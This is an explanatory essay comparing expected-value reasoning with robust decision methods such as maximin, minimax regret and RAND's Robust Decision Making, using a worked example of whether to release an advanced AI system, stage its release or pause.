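# Expected value or robustness: how to decide about advanced AI under deep uncertainty

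## What makes decisions about advanced AI hard to calculate

Expected-value reasoning and robust decision-making are two ways to choose when the outcome depends on facts the decision-maker does not know. In expected-value reasoning, the decision-maker gives every possibility a probability and takes the option with the best average outcome. This is the orthodox theory in economics and philosophy. Robust methods, such as Robust Decision Making and info-gap theory, come mostly from engineers and policy analysts who plan water supplies, infrastructure and defence. They doubt the probabilities needed to calculate expected value, so they look for options that do acceptably well even if those probabilities, or the model behind them, are wrong.

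Advanced AI raises the choice between expected value and robustness for two very different decision-makers. One is a strategist (a government, laboratory or funder) deciding how AI development should go, for instance whether a company should release a powerful system now, in stages, or not for some years. The other is an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions step by step, using a model of the world learned from data. The strategist makes a few decisions, argues about them for months and cannot go back to see how the alternatives would have turned out. An agent may make thousands of decisions a day and see most of their results within seconds, but it interprets those results through its model, which may be wrong in ways the agent cannot represent.

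### States, credences and averages

Decision theorists begin with a table. Each row is an option, each column is a state, meaning one complete way the world might be, and each cell is the outcome of that option in that state. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) uses the example of roulette, where the options are the bets, the states are the slots where the ball can land, and each cell holds what the gambler gets.

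A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. On a fair wheel with 37 slots, a gambler's credence that the ball will land on thirteen should be 1/37. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV(option) = sum over all states of (probability of the state × value of the option in that state)

A one-euro roulette bet on thirteen wins 35 euros with probability 1/37 and loses one euro with probability 36/37, so its expected value is (35 − 36)/37, a loss of just under three cents. When outcomes are measured by how good they are for the decision-maker rather than in money, the same average is called expected utility.

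Bets in roulette are easy to calculate because the possible bets and slots are already listed and the wheel's construction fixes the odds. Helgeson points out that formal decision theory starts from a finished table of options and possible outcomes, whichever decision rule one then applies. A strategist thinking about advanced AI has to draw up that table first.

### From risk to ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable uncertainty, which he called "risk", from the unmeasurable kind, for which he kept the word "uncertainty". Many later writers start from this distinction. Knight compared a champagne producer with a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory. The producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. The manufacturer has no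 comparable record, because too few past cases resemble the expansion.

Knight knew that this line is blurry in real cases. The manufacturer will still estimate the chance of success and have some idea of how far to trust the estimate. Knight even granted that someone who has to bet, knowing only that an urn holds red and black balls, must in practice act as if the chances were equal. The two camps still dispute whether acting on even odds is the same as having grounds for them.

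*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) replaced Knight's two categories with a scale. The scale starts at determinism, the unattainable ideal of knowing everything precisely. The next level is statistical uncertainty, which numbers can describe adequately, as when a laboratory tests a model on ten thousand harmful requests and reports how often it complied, with a margin of error. Under scenario uncertainty, people can list what might happen, such as the ways a rival government might respond to a pause in AI development, but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to attach probabilities. Under recognised ignorance, people know that they understand too little even to build sensible scenarios. For example, researchers may know that training shapes an AI system's goals but lack a theory good enough to build such scenarios about the goals of a much more capable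 system. The scale ends at total ignorance, where people do not know that they do not know.

Walker and colleagues note that a statistical margin of error is valid only if the model is a reasonably good description and the data represent the circumstances in which the model will be used. If real users phrase harmful requests in ways that the ten thousand test requests did not cover, the laboratory's margin of error is not a reliable guide, however narrow it is. Walker and colleagues also distinguish the level of uncertainty from its location. An analyst may have the right equations but be unsure of the numbers in them (parameter uncertainty), or may be unsure of the equations themselves (uncertainty about model structure).

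Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between two expeditions to show why the level of uncertainty matters. Captain Cook could chart a course around the globe years in advance. Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored American West, knew they would meet forks in the road but not where or when. For journeys like Lewis and Clark's, Walker and colleagues recommend plans that succeed in many situations or are easy to change.

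Deep uncertainty is the usual name for the lower part of this scale. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Under this definition, a decision maker can face deep uncertainty even when every expert is confident. If half of a panel is sure that a technology will arrive in 2028 and the other half is sure of 2060, whoever has to act on their advice is still very uncertain. *Deep Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, counts expert disagreement and doubt about model structure among the uncertainties that probabilities cannot handle. A defender of expected value would reply that one can always average the experts' estimates, which is true, but people can still disagree about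 how much to trust the average.

Three narrower terms name particular ways in which a probability can fail.

Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty that no single probability distribution captures. In Knight's urn, for example, the evidence is compatible with any mixture of red and black balls. One way to represent ambiguity is with a credal set, a set of probability distributions treated as compatible with the evidence. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) suggest adding a level to Walker and colleagues' scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases where the evidence supports a set of probabilities but not a single one.

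Misspecification means that the true process lies outside the set of models the decision-maker considers. For example, a delivery robot that has only driven on dry floors might consider many values for how well its wheels grip, but always assume that the grip is the same across the whole floor. If somebody spills oil in one corner, no single value will be right, however long the robot adjusts its estimate. Many mathematical guarantees about learning agents depend on the opposite condition, called realizability, in which the true process is among the models considered.

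Unawareness is the failure to think of a relevant state, option or outcome. Most forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still did not carry the traffic forecasters had predicted. Adjusting the probabilities in those forecasts would not have added the missing airlines, so unawareness is also an objection to expected-value reasoning. Robust methods can have the same problem, because an analyst can only test a plan against futures that a person or a computer search has come up with.

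### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of AI progress published in 2026 show several of these problems at once. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), published in June, reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

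These milestones differ, and each is stricter than the other in some respects. The institute asked about a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. This requires less skill than beating the top experts, but the system must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists. The 2050 date also assumes that the milestone is reached before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, on that assumption, a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two medians gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039. Lifland and colleagues gave about two or three times that probability to a more demanding level of skill being reached more than a decade sooner. The institute's extra conditions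 probably explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

Timing also explains some of the difference. The institute's survey closed on 11 May, before METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, made the estimate that most influenced the November forecast. METR estimated that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. They tried different parameters and changes to the model to find out what had gone wrong. Although they know the model well, they reached no strong conclusion about whether its parameters or its structure was at fault.

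The median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

The estimates also change. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. FutureSearch, another forecasting organisation, observes that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had moved their dates later during 2025 before bringing them forward in early 2026. Forecasters should revise their estimates on new evidence, but a strategist who bases a five-year plan on this quarter's median should expect a different median next quarter.

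*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a strong dispute over how far the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially as effective computing power rises. The answer can change the predicted dates enormously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the institute's panel, found that across all its questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. A strategist who adopts one expert's probabilities, even with that expert's error bars, therefore accounts for only about half of the uncertainty in the field.

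### Three policies and three states

An invented example lets us compare decision rules on the same numbers. A strategist must choose between releasing an advanced AI system immediately, releasing it in stages with checks between them, and pausing for a long time. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. There are three possible states: alignment is easy and present methods suffice, alignment is hard and present methods fail, or a rival moves first. Each option has a value in each state, on a scale from 0, a catastrophe, to 100.

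| Policy | Alignment easy | Alignment hard | A rival moves first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged release | 80 | 55 | 50 |
| Long pause | 40 | 70 | 10 |

The table is deliberately crude so that readers can work through it by hand. It treats hard alignment and a rival moving first as separate cases, although they could both happen, and it uses a single column for every way a rival might move first.

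Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. The remaining probability, 1 − p, splits 7:2 between "easy" and "rival", so that "easy" gets 7(1 − p)/9 and "rival" gets 2(1 − p)/9. The expected values follow:

- Release: (100 × 7 + 60 × 2)/9 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 91.1(1 − p)
- Staged release: (80 × 7 + 50 × 2)/9 × (1 − p) + 55p = 73.3 − 18.3p
- Long pause: (40 × 7 + 10 × 2)/9 × (1 − p) + 70p = 33.3 + 36.7p

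The strategist's best estimate is p = 0.1, which makes the probabilities 0.7 for "easy", 0.1 for "hard" and 0.2 for "rival". Release then has an expected value of 82, staged release 71.5 and the long pause 37. Release has the highest expected value when p is below about 0.24, staged release when p is between about 0.24 and 0.73, and the long pause when p is higher.

Other rules, such as maximin, use the table without any probabilities. A strategist who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes are 0 for release, 50 for staged release and 10 for the long pause, so the strategist chooses staged release.

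Regret is how much worse an option does in a state than the best option for that state. If alignment turns out to be hard, the best policy was the long pause, worth 70. Release is worth 0 in that state, so its regret there is 70. The same subtraction in every column gives:

| Policy | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if a rival moves first | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
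| Staged release | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Long pause | 60 | 0 | 50 | 60 |

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, and it also leads to staged release in this example. Its agreement with maximin depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the strategist had a fourth policy worth 51 in every state. Its worst outcome would be better than staged release's 50, so a follower of maximin would switch to it. A follower of minimax regret would stay with staged release, because the fourth policy gives up 49 points if alignment turns out to be easy.

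## The case for maximising expected value

Release has the highest expected value on the strategist's best estimate, yet maximin and minimax regret both favour staged release. A gambler who places thousands of bets has reason to care about the average, because the winnings per bet will settle close to it. But a strategist releases a powerful AI system only once, so the main arguments for expected value do not rely on repetition. They start from rules that a consistent person would want to follow even in a single choice, and prove that anyone who follows them chooses as if maximising an expected value.

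### Savage's axioms

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954). Savage starts from preferences between options, without assuming any probabilities. His first axiom requires a person to be able to rank any two options, and forbids circular rankings. For example, someone who prefers release to staged release, staged release to a pause, and a pause to release has no best option. Savage admitted that he could not refute someone content with circular preferences. He could say only that finding them in himself made him as uncomfortable as a logical contradiction, and that he never found it difficult to reverse one of the preferences.

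The second axiom grew out of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property. He would buy it if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

The axiom P2 requires more than the businessman example suggests. It says that if two options have the same outcome in some state, that shared outcome should not affect which of them is better. Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that the businessman compares two options, whereas P2 links the rankings of two different pairs. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) likewise treat the principle as an informal idea behind the axioms.

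Suppose that release and staged release were both worth 0 if a rival moved first, with their other values unchanged. P2 requires the strategist to rank them the same way if that shared value were 60 instead. Expected value always passes this test, because the shared value adds the same amount to both averages. Maximin fails because its ranking can depend on a state in which the two policies do not differ. When the shared value is 0, both policies have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. When it is 60, the worst outcome is 0 for release and 55 for staged release, so maximin favours staged release.

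Many people break P2 too, and Savage was one of them. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain money. He then offered an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, and most prefer the larger prize. Pawitan and Lee lay out both choices as a lottery with 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option a person takes. On the other eleven tickets, the two options pay the same amounts in the second choice as in the first. Under P2, a person who takes the certain money should therefore take the 11% chance. Savage first chose as most people do, then reversed his second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee ask why he did not reverse the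 first choice instead, since P2 requires only that the two agree.

The other five axioms are less intuitive. One is that a person who would rather bet on one event than another should still prefer that bet when the prize gets bigger. Another rules out any outcome so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it would reverse a preference. Savage proved that a person's preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if there is a single probability distribution over the states, and a utility function with upper and lower limits, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

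### What the theorem leaves open

Savage's theorem shows that a consistent person chooses as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, but not that the person has those probabilities in mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, that a person's actual beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of why the representation fits.

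The axioms also leave the choice of probabilities open. Two strategists can satisfy all seven axioms even if one thinks alignment is almost certainly easy and the other thinks it is almost certainly hard. Savage compared his theory to logic, which requires people to amend contradictory beliefs but doesn't determine how.

A more serious doubt concerns the requirement that a person rank every pair of options. A strategist who cannot tell whether a long pause is better or worse than staged release violates the first axiom. Heal and Millner (2015), writing about climate policy, trace the authority of expected utility largely to Savage and question whether rational people must hold a single probability distribution. Savage considered allowing some pairs to be incomparable and guessed that this would be unproductive, but he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

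In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, the philosopher John Broome (2013) writes that the only sound justification he knows for expected utility theory is to defend its axioms one by one. He acknowledges genuine reasons for doubt but still thinks the theory is nearer the truth than its rivals. That seems a fair assessment of what Savage achieved. A critic has to name the axiom to give up and explain why choices that violate it are reasonable.

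### Sure losses and dominated options

Two other arguments conclude that credences should obey the rules of probability, without relying on Savage's full set of axioms. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently developed one based on betting in the 1920s. Suppose a strategist's credences are 0.7 for "easy", 0.2 for "hard" and 0.2 for "rival", which add up to 1.1, and the strategist treats them as fair prices for bets. The strategist will pay 70 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if alignment is easy, and 20 euros for a similar ticket on each of the other two states. The three tickets cost 110 euros and exactly one of them pays out, so the strategist loses 10 euros whatever happens. If the credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could profit by buying the tickets from the strategist instead. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that bettors can avoid all such guaranteed losses only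 if their credences obey the rules of probability.

As Pawitan and Lee explain, the argument assumes that the bettor has an exact price in mind, would take either side of the bet at that price, and stakes little enough that each euro matters equally. The first assumption matters most here. A strategist might buy the ticket on "hard" for up to 10 euros, sell it for 40 or more, and refuse to bet at any price in between. Nobody can guarantee the strategist a loss just because the two prices differ. The sure-loss argument therefore rules out contradictory credences, but it does not require exact ones.

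In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald started from options instead of beliefs. An option is admissible if no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. Wald's complete class theorem shows that if there are finitely many states and the decision-maker may also choose between options at random, every admissible option maximises expected value for at least one assignment of probabilities to the states. Statisticians call such an option a Bayes rule. With infinitely many states, the result needs further technical conditions, and the admissible options may include limits of Bayes rules.

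Maximin prefers the policy worth 51 in every state to staged release. That policy is admissible, so some set of probabilities must make it the best of the four. It is best only if the probability of "easy" is less than 1%, that of "hard" is between 15% and 20%, and that of "rival" is between 80% and 85%. A defender of expected value can ask whether the strategist believes probabilities close to these and, if not, why the strategist would act as though they were right.

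Savage wrote that the study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he did not mean this with mathematical finality. That reservation matters because Wald's theorem only supplies probabilities that would justify a choice already made. A follower of maximin can therefore accept the calculation but deny holding those probabilities as beliefs. Release, staged release and the long pause are all admissible, so the strategist cannot use the theorem to choose among them.

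### Doing one's best with the probabilities

Broome's advice on climate policy, as Mogensen and Thorstad quote it, is to stick with expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". He accepts that the evidence does not settle every probability. In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, he notes that the axioms also apply in situations without objective probabilities.

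Maximising expected value need not make a decision-maker reckless. Broome gives the example of a fire extinguisher, which can be worth buying even though the house will probably never burn. He complains that climate scientists concentrate on the most likely amount of warming. More than half of the published probability distributions for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations) gave more than a 5% chance that it exceeds 6.7°C. Someone calculating an expected value has to include that possibility and decide how bad it would be, which Broome regards as a moral judgement.

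The same judgement can change the choice between the three policies. Release is the best policy in two of the three states, which together have a probability of 0.9. But if the catastrophe were worth −105 instead of 0, roughly twice as far below a complete success, the expected value of release would fall to that of staged release. Anything worse would make staged release the better choice without any change in the probabilities. (Very small probabilities of very large losses raise further problems.)

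### Doubt about the model

A Bayesian, someone who holds credences and revises them by the rules of probability, treats doubt about a model as one more uncertainty. Savage illustrated this with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, the two possible states, a good egg or a rotten one, become four, one for each combination of the two uncertainties.

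In the same way, a strategist can average two models of AI training. Suppose one model gives a 2% chance that alignment is hard and the other gives 42%. If the strategist has a credence of 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, the average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.1. Release remains the best policy until the credence in the pessimistic model rises above about 56%. For this one decision, a strategist who maximises expected value treats the average of two very different models exactly like a well-measured 10%. Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments suggest that many people object to that.

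Both models may be wrong, so a careful Bayesian keeps some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". If the catch-all gets 10% and the probabilities of the other states shrink in proportion, release keeps its lead unless staged release would be more than 94.5 points better in the unknown case. If the catch-all gets 20%, the threshold falls to 42 points. This calculation doesn't estimate how well either policy would do in the unknown case. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher Richard Bradley's argument that unawareness requires only trivial changes to the rules for rational belief at a given moment. Even so, a strategist still has to assign some value to each policy's outcome in a case that nobody can describe.

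Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life in advance for every possible state of the world, and said that even a picnic was beyond such planning. In practice, people confine their attention to what he called a small world, and he could give no general rule for choosing one.

Sensitivity analysis tests how much the guesses matter. Among the three policies, the best choice changes only where the probability of hard alignment passes 24.4% or 72.7%. Estimates of 2%, 10% and 20% therefore all lead to the same policy. An estimate of 30% makes staged release the best choice, but only by about four points. The strategist needs to know whether the probability is above or below 24.4%, which is easier than knowing the probability itself.

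### Paying to find out

Savage's cook can also break the sixth egg into a saucer and inspect it, but then has to wash the saucer. The value of information is the increase in expected value from being able to choose after seeing it.

Suppose the strategist could learn for certain whether alignment is hard. The answer would be yes with probability 0.1, and the strategist would then choose the long pause, worth 70. It would be no with probability 0.9, and the strategist would then choose release, worth 91.1 on average. The expected value of choosing after the answer is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 91.1 = 89. Without the answer it is 82, so perfect information is worth 7 points. No study of this question could be worth more, so waiting for one would not be worthwhile if the delay lowered the expected value by more than 7 points, for instance by giving a rival time to move first.

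A realistic test might raise an alarm in 80% of cases where alignment is hard and in 10% of cases where it is not. An alarm would raise the probability of hard alignment from 10% to 47%, and the strategist would switch to staged release. If the test raised no alarm, the probability would fall to about 2%, and the strategist would release. The expected value with the test is 84.8, so the test is worth 2.8 points. A weaker test that could never raise the probability above 24.4% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the strategist would release whatever the result.

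Maximising expected value does not favour rigid plans either. Savage counted a plan with contingencies as a single option, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it is rotten. A strategist can likewise calculate the expected value of releasing a system to a few users and withdrawing it if certain failures appear.

### The optimizer's curse

A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased, because options whose value is overestimated are more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, reproduced in an Effective Altruism Forum article, *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages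 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. In a later correction to some of their other figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected before doing the analysis. When both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

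adjusted value = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

where k = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose that comparable policies have an average value of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Nobody has tried an immediate release on this scale, so the strategist gives the estimate of 82 an error of 20. Smaller staged releases have a track record, so the strategist gives the estimate of 71.5 an error of 10. For immediate release, k is 100/500, or 0.2, and the adjusted value is 56.4. For staged release, k is 0.5 and the adjusted value is 60.8. The strategist, still maximising expected value, now prefers staged release.

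Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument without mentioning the curse directly. In GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, he criticises donors who put rough guesses into an explicit formula and act on the result. A donor with a sensible prior should give little weight to an estimate that is very high but very uncertain. In a follow-up for GiveWell, Karnofsky showed that it can be rational to require a minimum level of estimated cost-effectiveness and, beyond that, to look for robust evidence instead of the highest estimate. In practice this comes close to robust satisficing, although Karnofsky derives it from Bayesian reasoning.

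The weakness of this adjustment is its dependence on the prior. If comparable policies varied with a standard deviation of 40 instead of 10, the adjusted values would be 75.6 for release and 70.2 for staged release, putting release ahead again. An analyst comparing hundreds of charities can estimate that spread from the charities themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate a prior in this way. Three policies for a technology without close precedents provide almost no data for estimating a prior, so the adjusted values here are still guesses.

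### Are the numbers invented?

Critics say that a figure such as 0.1 for hard alignment is invented. Defenders of expected value reply that refusing to state a number only hides it. A strategist who accepts the values in the table and chooses the long pause acts as if the probability of hard alignment were above 0.727. Once somebody writes the probability down, others can challenge it. They can also break it into parts, which de Finetti considered the practical purpose of the rules of probability. For example, there might be a 40% chance that training gives a system the wrong goals and a 25% chance that testing would then miss them, which together give 10%.

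This reply works well against people who accept expected value but would rather not calculate it. Against anyone else it assumes what is in dispute, because 0.727 follows from the choice only if the strategist is maximising expected value. Someone who chose staged release by maximin did not use a hidden probability. Even if the strategist does maximise expected value, choosing staged release shows only that their probability lies between 0.244 and 0.727.

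Savage himself was uneasy about precision. His axioms imply that he could state, to any number of decimal places, his probability that the next president would be a Democrat, but he admitted that he could state it only roughly. He did not think he could excuse this mismatch as the ordinary inexactness of a scientific theory, because his theory was a code of consistency rather than a set of predictions.

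Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the best policy on a best guess may still do badly, or even be catastrophic in expectation, on other probabilities consistent with the evidence. For instance, if the probability of hard alignment were 0.5, release would be worth 45.6 and staged release 64.2. A Bayesian will answer that if 0.5 is credible, it should already have raised the average above 0.1. That is correct, but it requires the strategist to decide how credible 0.5 is, and the evidence may be as little help with that as with whether alignment is hard.

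## Robust Decision Making: testing plans against many futures

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from the American research institute RAND, put off judging how likely different futures are until they know whether the answer matters. They simulate how a plan would turn out in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for conditions shared by those in which it fails. They then ask how likely those conditions are.

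Robert Lempert, one of the method's founders, describes its current form in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), a chapter of *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research* (Mearns, Forest and colleagues, 2025). He calls RDM "agree-on-decisions" and the ordinary approach "agree-on-assumptions", because the ordinary approach requires the parties to agree on probabilities before they can rank the options. One political reason not to start with probabilities is that opponents of a policy based on a forecast can attack the forecast instead of the policy, even if the policy would also make sense under many other forecasts.

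### From stories to simulations

RDM grew out of three older practices. In one of them, scenario planning, people write a few contrasting stories about the future without saying which is most likely. South Africans debating the end of apartheid used scenarios such as Ostrich, in which the government carried on as usual, and Icarus, in which a government swept to power on promises it could not keep. The names gave people a shorthand for arguing about their choices. But Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the founding text of RDM, object that any choice of a few stories is arbitrary. People also prefer plots built around one dramatic event, so they tend to leave out slow changes. And scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies.

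Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. James Dewar and colleagues devised it to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the load-bearing assumptions, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and ask which could fail during the plan's lifetime. For staged release, one such assumption is that tests will catch dangerous behaviour before the next stage begins. A company could make this assumption more likely to hold by paying for better tests, prepare for its failure by keeping the ability to withdraw the system, and watch for incidents caused by behaviour the tests missed.

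The third ingredient is exploratory modelling, which means running a model many times, with a different set of guesses each time, to learn what would follow if each set were right. Steven Bankes of RAND proposed this in 1993 for models that nobody can check against reality, such as a model of the next fifty years. He distinguished it from the way engineers simulate an aircraft, where they gather everything they know into one model, check it against real flights and then use it as a substitute for the aircraft.

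Lempert, Popper and Bankes recall that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day. Some of the predictions were good, but nobody in 1893 could have said which. Lempert and colleagues therefore want a plan to do reasonably well across a large and varied set of futures. People cannot check this in their heads, because their mental simulations usually involve no more than three variables.

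### The procedure

The parties to the decision first draw up four lists:

- uncertainties outside their control, such as how good safety tests will be or how closely a rival follows
- options, such as the number of release stages and the length of the checks between them
- relationships, usually in the form of a computer model, that connect the options and uncertainties to outcomes
- measures of success, which may differ from one party to another

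The analysts then use the model to test each option in every future. They choose varied futures, including any that current knowledge does not rule out, however unlikely it seems. Next they search the results for the conditions under which each option fails. They show the parties each option's trade-offs under those conditions, and together they try to design a better option, which the analysts test in the same way. The new option is often a plan that changes when certain warning signs appear.

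The parties may also change the lists as they learn. The drawback of this flexibility is that two groups that start from different lists may end with different recommendations. Lempert writes in his chapter for Mearns and colleagues that researchers do not yet know when the process leads to the same answer regardless of its starting point.

### Finding where a plan fails

A minister or a board can do little with a table of several thousand simulation results. Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to summarise the failures in a few simple conditions. Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. The analyst marks every simulated future as a success or a failure. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures and trims thin slices from its sides, one at a time. At each step, it compares the possible trims and keeps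 the one that brings the greatest improvement, according to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a modelling toolkit for transport planners.

Two numbers describe the resulting box. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it. Density is the share of futures inside it that are failures.

Suppose an analyst simulates staged release in 100 futures, which combine ten levels of test quality (1 is the worst) with leads over the nearest rival of one to ten months. In this toy model, the plan fails whenever the two numbers add up to 7 or less, because the company has neither good tests nor enough time to make up for bad ones. That happens in 21 futures. PRIM works only from the 100 results, without the rule that produced them. Trimming off the best test level removes ten successes and raises the density from 21% to 23%. Trimming off the worst level would remove six failures and lower the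 density to 17%, so PRIM makes the first cut. Further cuts produce these boxes, among others:

| Conditions that define the box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 21 | 100% | 21% |
| Tests at 6 or below, lead of 6 months or less | 36 | 21 | 100% | 58% |
| Tests at 5 or below, lead of 5 months or less | 25 | 19 | 90% | 76% |
| Tests at 4 or below, lead of 4 months or less | 16 | 15 | 71% | 94% |
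| Tests at 3 or below, lead of 4 months or less | 12 | 12 | 57% | 100% |

No box reaches 100% on both measures, because the failures form a triangle. The analyst has to choose a box and might take the one in the third row. It describes a scenario that people can remember and discuss, "mediocre tests with a rival close behind", and accounts for 19 of the 21 failures.

The strategist can now try to repair the plan. Suppose hiring outside testers would raise test quality by two levels in every future. The plan would then fail in 10 futures instead of 21. But the company would pay for the testers in all 100 futures, and they would prevent failure in only 11. Whether hiring them is worthwhile depends partly on how likely those 11 futures are, so an RDM analyst brings in probabilities at this point.

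Real cases are messier. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free modelling package EMA Workbench, follows a study by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert with 882 simulated futures, 89 of them of interest. The first box contains 45 futures, all of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51%. Describing the box also takes limits on six inputs, which is a lot to explain to a board.

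### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, applied an early version of the method to a dispute about climate policy. In standard economic theory, an ideal policy for cutting greenhouse gas emissions includes a price on carbon, such as a tax. It is less clear whether governments should also subsidise clean technologies, because such subsidies have a mixed record and their value depends on how new technologies spread, which standard economic models represent poorly.

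Robalino and Lempert therefore built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many decision-makers affect one another. Each agent is a producer that needs energy and chooses among technologies with high, medium or low emissions, such as coal, gas and solar power. Agents have imperfect information about a new technology, but they can learn more by trying it or by asking others who have. The technology may also become cheaper as more agents adopt it. A good technology can therefore stay rare because few agents have tried it.

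Robalino and Lempert took plausible ranges for the model's 30 uncertain inputs from economic research. They also required the model to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and did not let technologies spread faster than the fastest on record. A search algorithm then looked for the most varied set of futures that met these conditions and produced 1,611. Although all of them matched the same history, their emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

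In each future, they compared four policies: no action, a carbon tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended for good once the technology won a large enough market share or failed to catch on within a set number of years. The main measure was regret in the present value of world economic output.

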